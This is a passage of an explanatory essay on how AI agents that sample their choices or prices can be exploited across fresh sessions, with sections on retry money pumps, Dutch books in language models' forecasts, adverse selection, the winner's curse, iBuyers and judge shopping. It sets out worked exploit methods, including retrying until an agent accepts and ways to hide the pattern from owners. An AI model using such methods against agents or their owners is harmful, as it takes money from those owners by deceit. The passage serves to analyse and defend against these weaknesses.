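Few agents will satisfy all these conditions exactly, so Nascimento examines small violations. He measures the distance between two sets of choice probabilities by summing the absolute differences for every option in every choice. The smallest distance from an agent's probabilities to those of any random utility model equals the largest sure gain a trader can make with stakes of at most $1 per ticket.

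For example, one of the nearest random utility models to the agent with the 80% cycle makes each of the three choices two-thirds of the time, which is at the limit of the triangle inequality. Each 80% falls by 13.3 percentage points and each opposite 20% rises by the same amount, so the six differences add up to 0.8.

A trader can earn the same 80 cents by using both sides of each pair. The trader sells the agent the three 80-cent tickets and buys the three opposite tickets from it at 20 cents each, for a net gain of $1.80 before any tickets pay out. In the worst case, the trader then pays $1 on two tickets and collects $1 on one, which leaves 80 cents.

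A trader can gain less from smaller inconsistencies. In another of Nascimento's examples, an agent chooses evenly among four numbered options, except that when offered any three of them, it picks the lowest-numbered one 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. No random utility model fits these choices, but one comes within 0.1. With the same limit on stakes, a trader could guarantee a gain of no more than 10 cents.

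An agent that chooses by sampling can be coherent and still make bad choices. If it gives each option a fixed score and chooses by softmax, its choices fit a random utility model. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) note in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that this rule gives every option a positive probability and may permit the choice of "dominated" actions, for which a better alternative is available. For example, an agent offered either $50 or $40 for an item, on otherwise identical terms, will sometimes take $40. A language model may not be coherent, because its scores can change with the wording or with the other options on the list.

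### The retry pump

Now suppose an agent chooses a over b 80% of the time, b over c 80% of the time, and a over c 90% of the time. Its choice probabilities add up to 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.7 in one direction around the loop and 1.3 in the other, so they satisfy the triangle inequalities. A random utility model that fits them draws the ranking abc 70% of the time and the rankings acb, bac, and cba 10% of the time each.

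An exploiter can still run a money pump by retrying each step until the agent accepts.

1. The agent holds a, and the exploiter offers b in exchange. The agent accepts 20% of the time, so this takes five draws on average.
2. The exploiter offers c for b. The agent again accepts 20% of the time, which takes another five draws.
3. The exploiter offers to return a in exchange for c and a $1 fee. Suppose the 90% already allows for the fee, so this takes about 1.1 draws.

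After about 11 draws, the agent holds *a* again but has $1 less. At two cents a draw, the exploiter spends about 22 cents and keeps about 78 cents. A hundred rounds would cost the owner $100 and earn the exploiter about $78.

The pump works because the agent keeps its holdings between sessions but not its memory. When the next session opens, the agent's account still contains b, but the agent doesn't know that it gave up a to get b, or how many times it refused before. The calculation also assumes that the agent's choice doesn't depend on which option it already holds.

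A classic money pump needs at least three options, because an agent with fixed preferences can't strictly prefer a to b and also b to a. A random agent can be pumped with two. If it chooses a over b with probability q, moving it from a to b and back takes

1/(1 − q) + 1/q = 1/(q(1 − q))

draws on average. With q = 80%, this is 6.25 draws, fewer than the longer route through c. With q = 98%, it is about 51.

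The fee can also exceed what the agent would usually pay. Suppose the odds that the agent chooses a over b are 4 to 1 without a fee, and each dollar of fee halves them, so the agent is equally likely to accept or refuse at $2. These choices follow the softmax rule, so they are coherent at every fee. The exploiter moves the agent from a to b for free, which takes five draws on average, and then sells a back to it for a fee that can be more than $2.

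| Fee for returning a | Chance of acceptance per draw | Average draws per round | Exploiter's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 67% | 6.5 | $0.87 |
| $2 | 50% | 7 | $1.86 |
| $5 | 11% | 14 | $4.72 |
| $8 | 1.5% | 70 | $6.60 |
| $10 | 0.4% | 262 | $4.76 |

An exploiter who pays two cents a draw does best by asking for about $8, four times the fee at which the agent is indifferent. If draws were free, the exploiter could keep raising the fee up to any price limit set outside the model, because the chance of acceptance never reaches zero.

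This pump is easier to detect than repeated refund requests because each round leaves two or three completed trades in the owner's accounts. An owner who regularly compares holdings and cash would see that the agent keeps paying to return to the same position. The exploiter could hide this by trading under several names or by running only a few rounds with each owner.

### The two-quote book

An agent that quotes prices can be exploited with an even simpler trade. Suppose it quotes a price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and will buy or sell at that price. In each fresh session, the quote is equally likely to be 40, 50 or 60 cents. The exploiter waits for a quote of 40 cents and buys a ticket, then waits for a quote of 60 cents and sells it back, gaining 20 cents whether or not it rains.

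Each quote can be coherent on its own. An agent that prices a bet on rain at 40 cents would price a bet on no rain at 60 cents in the same session, and the two prices add up to $1. The average quote of 50 cents may even be an excellent forecast. The quotes are inconsistent only across sessions, but the two trades together form a Dutch book in the strict sense, because the agent loses money whether or not it rains.

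The exploiter needs six draws on average, three for each quote. At two cents a draw, they cost 12 cents and leave a profit of 8 cents on one ticket. If the agent will trade a hundred tickets at a time, the same six draws bring in $20 before that cost, so limiting the size of each trade protects the owner more than the price error on one ticket would suggest.

Even when quotes vary only slightly, an exploiter can find a wider gap between the highest and lowest by collecting more of them. If the quotes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 cents, that gap averages about 9 cents for ten quotes and about 15 cents for a hundred.

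In the rain example, the agent could remove the whole gain from resampling by selling for 10 cents above its estimate and buying for 10 cents below, but honest traders would pay that margin too.

### Real cycles and random errors

Much of the research on money pumps examines whether people's preferences are really cyclic. A common test is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, also chooses a over c at least half the time. The agent in the three-step pump passes this test easily.

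In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that failing the test doesn't prove that someone has cyclical preferences. In their example, a student offers his advisor two meeting places at a time. She chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. She does this because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always chooses the nearer place. Her ranking is consistent on any given day but changes between days.

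A second advisor chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. He passes the test, but no mixture of consistent rankings can produce these figures, because any mixture that produced the first two would choose the alumni center over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore prefer the triangle inequality as a test. They reanalyzed 107 data sets in which groups of people had chosen between pairs of options, including some from experiments designed to produce cycles. Only 12 fell outside the range that consistent rankings allow, and only four of those violations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

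Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, reply that the triangle inequality can't settle whether preferences are transitive either. Someone might always prefer x to y, y to z, and x to z, but make mistakes in 5% of choices between neighboring options and 25% of choices between x and z. Their choices would violate the inequality (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, above the limit of 2) even though their preferences are transitive.

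Their solution is to use response times. People tend to decide slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when random errors are most likely to reverse a choice. If cycles came from errors, most should therefore include at least one slow decision. In a preliminary check of two earlier experiments, every decision was fast in 54% of the cycles in one and 90% in the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude from their fuller analysis that a substantial share of the cycles reflect real preferences. The most frequent cycles involved a chain of small concessions, such as repeatedly accepting a slightly lower prize for a slightly better chance of winning, followed by a large step back to the start.

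Response times probably wouldn't work as well for a language model, because they depend largely on how much text it writes. The cause of the variation also matters less to an exploiter than to a psychologist. The person who makes mistakes in 25% of choices between x and z could be moved from x to z and back in about 5.3 draws on average, even though their preferences contain no cycle.

A real cycle in the agent's choices would let the exploiter work faster. The agent with the 80% cycle accepts each step four times out of five, so a full round takes an average of 3.75 draws, compared with 6.25 for going back and forth between two options. If all three probabilities in a cycle are equal, going around the cycle is faster only when they exceed two-thirds. Above that same threshold, the choices no longer fit a random utility model. The exploiter can therefore pump an agent whose choices are coherent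 in this sense, but incoherence makes the pump faster.

The reason for the variation does matter to the owner. The advisor might gladly pay a small fee each day to meet closer to her classroom, because each payment gets her a shorter walk. After a week, she would be back where she started with less money, but nobody would have cheated her. An agent that samples its choices gets no such benefit, because the owner's situation has not changed between draws.

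### Expected losses and certain losses

A Dutch book guarantees a loss, while a retry pump shows only an expected loss, because the number of draws depends on luck. Any reasonable gambler sometimes accepts an expected loss, but that should not reassure the owner much.

In the three-step pump, the exploiter is certain to collect the fee once a round is complete but doesn't know in advance how many draws the round will take. Over many rounds, this uncertainty becomes small relative to the total number of draws. A hundred rounds take 1,111 draws on average, with a standard deviation of about 63. The draws would therefore cost the exploiter an average of $22, usually give or take about $2.50, compared with $100 in fees.

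A single refund is nearly as safe for the customer. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, the customer would have to fail 2,500 times in a row before the attempts cost as much as the $50 refund, and the probability of that is less than one in a billion billion. If attempts are free, the customer can't lose money.

The exploiter doesn't need to predict individual draws either. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, study a related problem in which a consumer buys goods at changing prices. In their simplest example, the consumer buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when they cost $1 and $2. When the prices swap, the consumer buys two of the first and one of the second. In each period, a trader can sell the consumer the chosen bundle for $5 and buy the other bundle for $4. After both periods, the trader has gained $2 and has no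 goods left over.

Lanier and colleagues prove that when prices and purchases vary at random, a trader who knows only how often each price and each purchase occurs earns as much per period in the long run as one who foresees them all. Their consumer makes ordinary purchases and faces no repeated offers, but an exploiter with free retries is in a similar position. Knowing roughly how often the agent accepts is enough to choose a profitable trade.

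### Whether competition protects the agent

Economists have also argued that markets can protect people who are easy to exploit. If one trader charges the agent too much to get back to a, another can offer the same trade for less. In the fee example, the agent accepts an $8 fee in 1.5% of draws and a $1 fee in 67%, so a rival who charges $1 would usually make the trade first. Further competition would push the fee down to the cost of the draws, about 13 cents per round, or to almost nothing if retries were free.

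This protection works only if rivals can reach the agent before it accepts the worse offer. A trading agent on a busy exchange might see many offers at once, but the refund agent deals with one customer about one order, and no rival can offer the shop a cheaper way to refuse the same request. Even on an exchange, an exploiter can keep competing offers out of the conversation by opening private sessions.

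Competition may also do nothing to correct the agent's own quotes. If many customers wait for an unusually low price, they compete to buy, but the agent still sells at that price unless it lets them bid it up. An open market can even help them by giving them somewhere to resell what they bought.

### Dutch books in language models' forecasts

In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal searched for Dutch books in the probabilities that three language models stated for future events. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, both with reasoning, and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 32B, without reasoning. The questions were based on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future political, economic and technological events. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and had to answer each question with a single number between 0 and 1.

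Filbry and colleagues used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three requirements.

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- A more demanding version of an event can't be more likely than a less demanding one. Each scenario asked about six thresholds, such as the share of a region that an army would control.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

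When a model answered the related questions in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and requirement. When it answered them in a single chat, where it could see its earlier answers, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

These examples all come from separate chats with Gemini. The last column gives the smallest amount the model would lose on $1 tickets at its stated prices.

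| Pair of events | Stated probabilities | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election; someone who is not a Democrat wins | 50% and 55% | 5 cents |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026; it does not | 35% and 88% | 23 cents |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026; at least 75% | 60% and 80% | 20 cents |
| A conflict between India and Pakistan causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027; the death toll reaches four figures | 3% and 10% | 7 cents |

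For the Donbass pair, a trader would buy the 70% ticket from the model for 60 cents and sell the model the 75% ticket for 80 cents. If Russia controls at least 75%, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel. If it controls less than 70%, neither pays. The trader keeps 20 cents in both cases and gains another dollar if the share is in between.

The violation rates probably overstate how much money an exploiter could make. Filbry and colleagues count any difference as a violation, however small, on the grounds that a trader can always raise the stakes. But a real agent might limit its stakes or charge a margin that covers a five-cent gap. The test with six thresholds also has 15 pairs, and a single reversed pair counts as a violation.

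Some of the questions are not exact matches either. One pair asks whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive and whether he will still hold the job at the end of the year, but he could also resign. Another equates a court blocking a rule with striking it down, although a court can block a rule temporarily. A careful forecaster could give different probabilities in these cases without allowing a Dutch book.

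The comparisons also mix the effects of wording and sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, a model might give 3% in one chat and 10% in another even if the question were identical. Repeating each question in fresh chats would separate the two effects, and the spread of answers to a single wording would show how much an exploiter could make from a two-quote Dutch book.

Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models know the basic rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that carries over between chats. Training a model with a penalty for incoherent answers might make its average probabilities coherent, but its individual draws could still vary. The low rates in a single chat don't help much against an exploiter, who can open a new chat for every bet.

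## Noisy quotes in market making and auctions

An agent whose quotes are right on average can still lose money, because customers buy when its price is too low and leave when it is too high. Economists call this adverse selection. Dealers in financial markets protect themselves by widening their margins or reserving the right to withdraw a quote, and an agent's owner could do the same.

### How far off the best quote is

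Suppose a shop's agent sells refurbished laptops worth $500 each. In each new session it quotes $500 plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of $20. A reseller who can sell any laptop for $500 will buy at $485 but not at $515. Even if the reseller asks only once per laptop, the shop loses σ/√(2π), or about $8, per quote on average, including quotes that lead to no sale.

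A reseller who collects N quotes and takes the lowest does much better. Write each quote as v + σε, where v is the true value and ε is a standard normal error. The bell curve is symmetric, so the lowest of N errors is on average as far below zero as the highest is above it. If Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x, all N are below x with probability Φ(x)^N. The derivative of this expression is the density of the highest error, so the average highest error is

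m_N = ∫ x × N × Φ(x)^(N−1) × φ(x) dx

where φ is the density of the bell curve and the integral runs over all x. The lowest quote is therefore m_N × σ below the true value on average.

| Quotes collected | Average error of the best quote | On a $500 laptop with σ = $20 | Upper limit, σ√(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | $11 | 1.18σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | $31 | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | $50 | 3.03σ |
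| 1,000 | 3.24σ | $65 | 3.72σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ | $77 | 4.29σ |

The upper limit in the last column has a short proof. For any positive t, e^(t × highest error) is at most the sum of e^(tε) over all N errors, and the average of that sum is N × e^(t²/2). Because the exponential function curves upward, e^(t × m_N) is at most the average of e^(t × highest error). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives m_N ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). The limit is loose when N is small, but the ratio of the two columns slowly approaches 1 as N grows.

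### How a dealer covers its losses

The standard model of adverse selection in trading comes from *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985). It has four repeating steps.

1. A dealer posts an ask, the price at which it will sell one share, and a bid, the price at which it will buy one.
2. A trader arrives. The dealer can't tell whether this is an insider with information about the share's value or someone trading for personal reasons, such as a need for cash.
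3. The trader buys, sells or leaves.
4. The dealer revises its estimate of the value and posts new prices.

Competition between dealers pushes the expected profit on each trade down to zero.

In their numerical example, the share will be worth either $1 or $11. Suppose the two values are equally likely, which makes the average $6. Suppose also that one trader in five is an insider who knows the true value, and that the others buy or sell with equal probability at any price. A dealer who both bought and sold at $6 would lose $5 to every insider and, on average, earn nothing from anyone else.

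If the dealer raises the ask to A, then out of 100 traders, 10 on average are insiders who buy because the share is worth $11, and 40 are ordinary traders who buy anyway. The dealer breaks even on its sales when

10 × (11 − A) = 40 × (A − 6)

which gives an ask of $7. By the same reasoning, the bid is $5. The dealer then loses $4 to each of the 20 insiders and earns $1 from each of the 80 ordinary traders, or $80 in each direction. The gap between bid and ask, known as the spread, makes ordinary traders pay for the dealer's losses to insiders.

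The ask also equals the dealer's revised estimate after a sale. The share is worth $11 in all 10 of the insiders' purchases and, on average, in 20 of the 40 ordinary traders' purchases, or 30 of 50 in total. A purchase therefore raises the probability that the share is worth $11 to 60% and its average value to $7. The dealer then quotes the next trader an ask of $7.92 and a bid of $6. As trading continues, the price gradually comes to reflect the insiders' information and the spread shrinks.

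*Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early account of market making in which a dealer with a wider spread loses less to informed traders and earns more from ordinary ones. That holds only while ordinary traders keep trading. Glosten and Milgrom also consider ordinary traders who buy less as the price rises. There, if the share has a 20% chance of being worth $11 and 30% of traders are informed, the dealer can't break even at any ask price that ordinary buyers would pay.

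### Knowing the value and seeing several quotes

Unlike an insider, who profits from knowing more about the share than the dealer does, a customer who resamples may know less about the laptop than the agent does. If the customer collects 25 quotes, their average is usually within a few dollars of the agent's typical price, because averaging cuts the standard deviation from $20 to $4. The customer can then tell, without knowing anything about laptops, that $465 is an unusually low quote for this agent.

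The dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model raises its price after each purchase, so an insider's next purchase is less profitable. An agent in a fresh session does not raise its price this way, so the reseller can keep buying laptops at the same average discount until the shop runs out or someone notices.

Noise is easier to find than missing information. An owner can ask the agent for the same price a hundred times and see how much the answers vary, but a dealer can't discover what insiders know by examining its own systems.

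### The winner's curse

The same arithmetic applies in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much. Oil drilling rights are a typical example, since the amount of oil doesn't depend on who drills. If ten companies make independent estimates that are right on average, the highest is about 1.54σ too high. A company that bids its full estimate will tend to win when it has overestimated the most, and so pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse.

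Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the problem in 1971 and offered it as an explanation for oil companies' unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes their claim that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued. It then builds a mathematical model of their hypothesis, which supports the claim under more general conditions.

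Thaler (1988) recommends a classroom demonstration in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, but the winning bid will probably be above it. Similarly, if customers choose an agent's most generous quote, its owner can't rely on the average quote being cautious. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson also produced this effect, the winner's curse, experimentally and found that uncertainty about the item's value affected how often it occurred and how large it was.

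The teaching site EconPort advises bidders to assume that their own estimate is the highest and to discount it. With normal errors, a bidder has to subtract m_N × σ to break even on average, and more to make a profit. If σ is $10 million, the break-even discount is $5.6 million with one rival, $15.4 million with nine and $25.1 million with ninety-nine. But more rivals also make a low bid less likely to win, which gives each company a reason to bid closer to its estimate, so the best bid depends on both effects. Fully rational bidders would allow for all this, and economists have long disputed how often the winner's curse occurs in real auctions.

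A seller can ask an agent that buys used laptops for an offer in ten fresh sessions and accept the highest. The agent then acts as all ten bidders, and its owner overpays by 1.54σ on average. The agent could discount its offers as an oil company does, but an oil company usually has some idea of how many rivals it faces. The agent can't see the other sessions, so it doesn't know whether to subtract nothing, as it should for one session, or 2.51σ, as it should for a hundred.

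### Out-of-date prices on stock exchanges

A price can also be wrong because it is old. When futures on the S&P 500 stock index move in Chicago, quotes for related funds and shares elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast traders race to trade at the old prices before dealers can cancel their quotes, which is called sniping or latency arbitrage. Budish, Cramton and Shim showed in 2015 that sniping can be profitable even when everyone sees the news at the same moment, because exchanges process orders one at a time and one has to come first. They estimated that sniping between S&P 500 futures and a fund tracking the same index was worth about $75 million a year.

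Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured the practice more broadly in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. They used nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, which showed who lost each race. The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, which accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

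The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. But total race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or £42 on every £1 million. Across the world's stock markets, that would be roughly $5 billion a year. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

One proposed reform is frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short time and processes them together, so being slightly faster no longer helps. This would protect an agent whose prices are slow to change, but not one whose prices vary randomly.

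### Algorithmic home buying

iBuyers such as Opendoor and Offerpad use pricing algorithms to make cash offers for houses within hours, then resell the houses they buy. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) examined sales in five American housing markets between 2013 and 2018. The iBuyers paid about 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar houses, and resold their houses for about 5% more than they had paid.

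That margin has to cover, among other costs, the losses on houses whose owners know about a problem missing from the algorithm's data, such as a badly maintained house next door. The iBuyers avoided the quarter of houses that were hardest to price and earned their lowest returns on houses that were difficult to value. When Buchak and colleagues ran a simulation in which the companies could not tell good houses from bad ones with the same listed features, the iBuyers' share of sales fell from about 5% to just above 1%. Piskorski, who co-wrote the study, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% of a house's price can make their market share collapse.

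A seller can also ask several iBuyers for offers. If four companies' valuations had independent errors with a standard deviation of 5%, the highest would be about 5% too high on average, which is as large as the resale margin. The companies probably use similar data, which would make their errors correlated and the effect smaller.

The property website Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would stop buying houses. Zillow (2021) reported a quarterly loss of $422 million for the business, including a write-down of about $304 million because it had paid more for houses than it now expected to sell them for. Columbia Business School puts the total losses at nearly $900 million.

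Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. The company had to forecast prices three to six months ahead and, according to WRAL TechWire, aimed to keep its return per house within 2 percentage points of its target. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that returns swung by about 12 points within two quarters, to an expected loss of 5 to 7%. The forecasts may then have become too pessimistic, since Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022) said the remaining houses were selling faster and on better terms than the company had projected.

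Buchak and colleagues emphasize adverse selection instead. In June 2021, the typical house found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Owners of good houses had little reason to accept a discount for a quick sale, but owners whose houses the algorithm had overvalued still wanted to sell to an iBuyer. Other iBuyers appear to have cut their purchases in late 2021, while Zillow kept expanding.

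Both explanations can be true, because forecasting errors produce the excessive offers that owners then accept. Neither involves random variation between repeated offers for the same house, so Zillow's losses are evidence about adverse selection in general rather than about resampling.

### Separating noise from other errors

An agent's quote can combine all three kinds of error:

quote = v + b + s + σε

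b is the error in the agent's valuation, s is the error from using an old price, and σε is the noise that changes with every session. Asking again at the same moment changes only the noise, so the lowest of N quotes averages v + b + s − m_N × σ.

| Error | Second quote at the same moment | Who can profit | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Different | Anyone who can collect several quotes | Less random answers, or one stored quote |
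| Forecasting error | Same | People who know more about the item | Better data and forecasts |
| Old price | Same | People who react to news faster | Faster updates |

Repeated requests in fresh sessions measure only the noise. Comparing the average quote with later resale prices measures the other two errors combined. The owner needs both measurements because a perfectly repeatable algorithm could have made the same bad forecasts as Zillow's, and an excellent forecaster could still lose $50 per laptop to a reseller who collects a hundred noisy quotes.

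### A wider margin

The shop can add a margin to every quote. To bring a reseller's average best price back up to $500, the margin must be m_N × σ, which is $31 for ten quotes and $50 for a hundred. For large N it grows roughly as σ√(2 ln N). With a hundred quotes and a $50 margin, the shop would still lose about $3 on average each time a reseller searched, because the reseller doesn't have to buy when the lowest quote is above $500.

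The owner also has to guess N, which depends on how much each attempt costs the exploiter, but a wrong guess matters less than the amount of noise. Limiting the reseller to ten quotes rather than a hundred lowers the margin from $50 to $31, while halving the noise instead, for example by averaging several internal quotes before answering, lowers it to $25.

Suppose honest customers ask only once and value the laptop at amounts spread evenly between $500 and $600. A $50 margin would drive away about half of them. The shop could charge a smaller margin and let honest customers cover its losses to resellers, as ordinary traders do in Glosten and Milgrom's model. If 5% of sales go to resellers who collect a hundred quotes, the shop needs a margin of about $5 to break even. A margin of $2.50 (5% of $50) would be too small, because honest customers buy more often when their quote is low, so the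 shop earns less than its full margin on an average sale to them.

But resellers may buy in bulk. If they want as many laptops as there are potential honest customers, the break-even margin rises to about $32, and roughly a third of the honest customers leave. The margin is higher than $25, half of $50, because it also has to make up for the customers who leave.

### A right to withdraw the quote

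Currency dealers have another defense, known as last look. After a customer accepts a dealer's price, the dealer has a short time to confirm or reject the trade. This protects dealers from sniping, because they can reject a trade if the market has moved since they sent the quote. When an AI agent quotes the prices, last look also removes one of the conditions for resampling, because the customer's acceptance no longer binds the agent's owner.

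The customer takes on the risk instead. Suppose a customer agrees to buy euros at $1.1000 each. If the market price rises to $1.1003 during the pause, the dealer can reject the trade and leave the customer to buy at the higher price. If the market price falls to $1.0997, the dealer can confirm the trade and keep the difference. New York's Department of Financial Services fined Barclays $150 million in 2015 over its use of last look.

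The laptop shop could have software withdraw any quote more than $10 below the true value. A reseller could never gain more than $10 per laptop, however many quotes they collected. But the shop would also withdraw about 31% of honest customers' quotes, all of them good prices for the customer. The remaining quotes would average about $510, so honest customers would pay more even though the shop had added no margin. If the shop also withdrew quotes more than $10 too high, the average would return to $500, but only 38% of quotes would remain.

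A shop with software that accurate could use it to set the price. Last look makes more sense for currency dealers, who learn something new between the quote and the trade. The shop's equivalent would be to check, before confirming a sale, how many quotes it has recently given for the same laptop. It could then withdraw a low quote if it had given fifty others, and honor the same quote for a customer who had asked once. But if several people had asked about that laptop, an honest customer could lose a good price because of someone else's requests.

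## Shopping for a favorable decision-maker in human institutions

Human institutions face the same selection problem when their members decide similar cases differently. Litigants who can choose a lenient judge, or withdraw and refile until they get one, will win more often than the court's average. Courts have tried more remedies than securities dealers have, including random assignment, binding refusals and a duty to disclose earlier attempts.

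### How much decision-makers differ

In American asylum cases, the chance of winning can differ widely between decision-makers. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analyzed 133,000 decisions by asylum officers, 140,000 by immigration judges, and thousands of appeals. To keep cases similar, it compared applicants of one nationality within one office or court. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%.

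The gaps have not closed since. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a research project that collects immigration court records, covers the six years to August 2025. Judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York City. TRAC warns that a judge's rate also depends on the applicants' nationalities, whether they have lawyers and whether they are in detention.

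Judges' decisions can also become more alike without becoming more accurate. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges granted asylum in 5.5% of cases in June 2026, down from 38.2% in August 2024. When almost every applicant loses, two judges will usually agree, whether or not they are right. Stephen Legomsky, an expert on asylum law, argues in WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* that some inconsistency may have to be tolerated, and warns against drastic responses to it.

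An applicant with an equal chance of drawing either of the two Miami judges would win 46.5% of the time. An applicant who could choose between them would win 88% of the time, and one who could start again after each loss, with a new random draw, would do almost as well, winning about 85% of the time within three attempts. Asylum applicants normally can't do either, so the differences between judges are mainly a source of unfairness to them, not a way to exploit the court.

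Patent examiners also vary. Lemley and Sampat found in 2012 that experienced examiners at the US patent office grant more applications than new ones and cite fewer examples of earlier technology. *Forum Crowding*, by Narechania, Kisch and Scoville, cites research showing that examiners with less time for each application are more likely to grant patents that later prove invalid. After a final rejection, an applicant can pay for further examination, but the same examiner usually handles it, so the second attempt is less independent of the first than a fresh session with an AI agent would be.

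### Choosing a judge by choosing a court

Most of the 94 federal trial courts in the United States assign cases to judges at random. Many of these courts, known as districts, have divisions in different towns, and some assign each case only to a judge in the division where it was filed. A plaintiff who files in a division with one judge knows in advance who will decide the case. Choosing a division to get a favorable judge is called judge shopping. It is narrower than forum shopping, which means choosing a favorable court.

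The American Bar Association (2023) cites a review of 19 lawsuits that Texas brought against federal laws and policies in 2021 and 2022. In 18 of them, the judge had been appointed by a president from the party opposed to the administration. Texas filed seven of the 18 in single-judge divisions and eight in divisions with two judges. Even if such presidents had appointed 70% of the available judges, random assignment would have produced at least 18 such cases only about 1% of the time.

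Patent owners also shopped for a judge by filing in Waco, Texas, where Alan Albright was the only one. In July 2022, his district began distributing Waco's new patent cases among its 12 judges. *Do Judicial Assignments Matter* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) compared filings before and after the change, leaving out cases related to earlier ones. Albright's share of the new cases fell from 100% to 11%, and new filings in Waco fell from 76 a month to 22. Most of the companies and investors that had been filing patent suits in the district stopped.

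Random assignment also let Ganglmair and colleagues compare Albright with other judges on similar cases. His cases got earlier trial dates, and defendants tried less often to pause the case or to argue that the patent covered something that can't be patented. Two of the three researchers had funding from a trade association of technology companies, which are often defendants in patent suits.

The result suggests that randomness discourages shopping when a second draw is hard to get. The district did not draw a new judge at random for a case that shared a patent with one already pending, so a patent owner couldn't get another chance at Albright by filing a second suit alongside the first. But Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) reports that patent plaintiffs moved to another federal court in Texas and flooded it with cases.

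In March 2024, the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, tried to extend random assignment. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) explains that there is less reason to keep a case in the local division when the ruling will affect a whole state or the country. Under the new policy, courts should therefore assign a lawsuit randomly among all the judges in the district if it seeks to block or compel the enforcement of a law or government policy statewide or nationwide.

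The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) anticipates that a plaintiff could get around the policy by filing a narrow case in a single-judge division, then asking for a nationwide order once the judge has the case. It recommends that if the plaintiff expands the case this way within 30 days, or before the case has made significant progress, the judge send it back for random assignment across the district.

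However, courts don't have to follow the policy. Federal law lets each district decide how to assign its own cases, and three days after the announcement the Judicial Conference (2024) wrote in a memo that the policy should not be read as limiting that discretion. WHDH's *Texas federal court district rebuffs effort to curb judge shopping tactic* reported that the judges of the Northern District of Texas met and decided to change nothing. In the Daily Journal's *Texas judges reject US courts anti judge shopping guidelines*, the law professor Paul Gugliuzza called the policy "entirely toothless". Conservative critics objected that it would favor liberal groups, which could still file in districts where most judges are Democratic appointees.

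Immigration lawsuits provide some evidence for both complaints. A study by Daniel and Alex Klerman, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shopped for courts during the Biden and Trump administrations, but only conservatives shopped for individual judges. The limited data so far suggest that neither the 2024 policy nor *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision, has curbed either practice. The Klermans recommend randomly assigning cases of national importance to judges across the country, which would also prevent plaintiffs from choosing a district.

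Congress could impose a rule that the districts have to follow. A 2023 bill would have capped the chance of drawing any particular judge at 25%. A Senate Republican has since proposed another bill, but court observers didn't expect it to make much difference (Bublé, *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*, July 2026).

### Withdrawing and refiling

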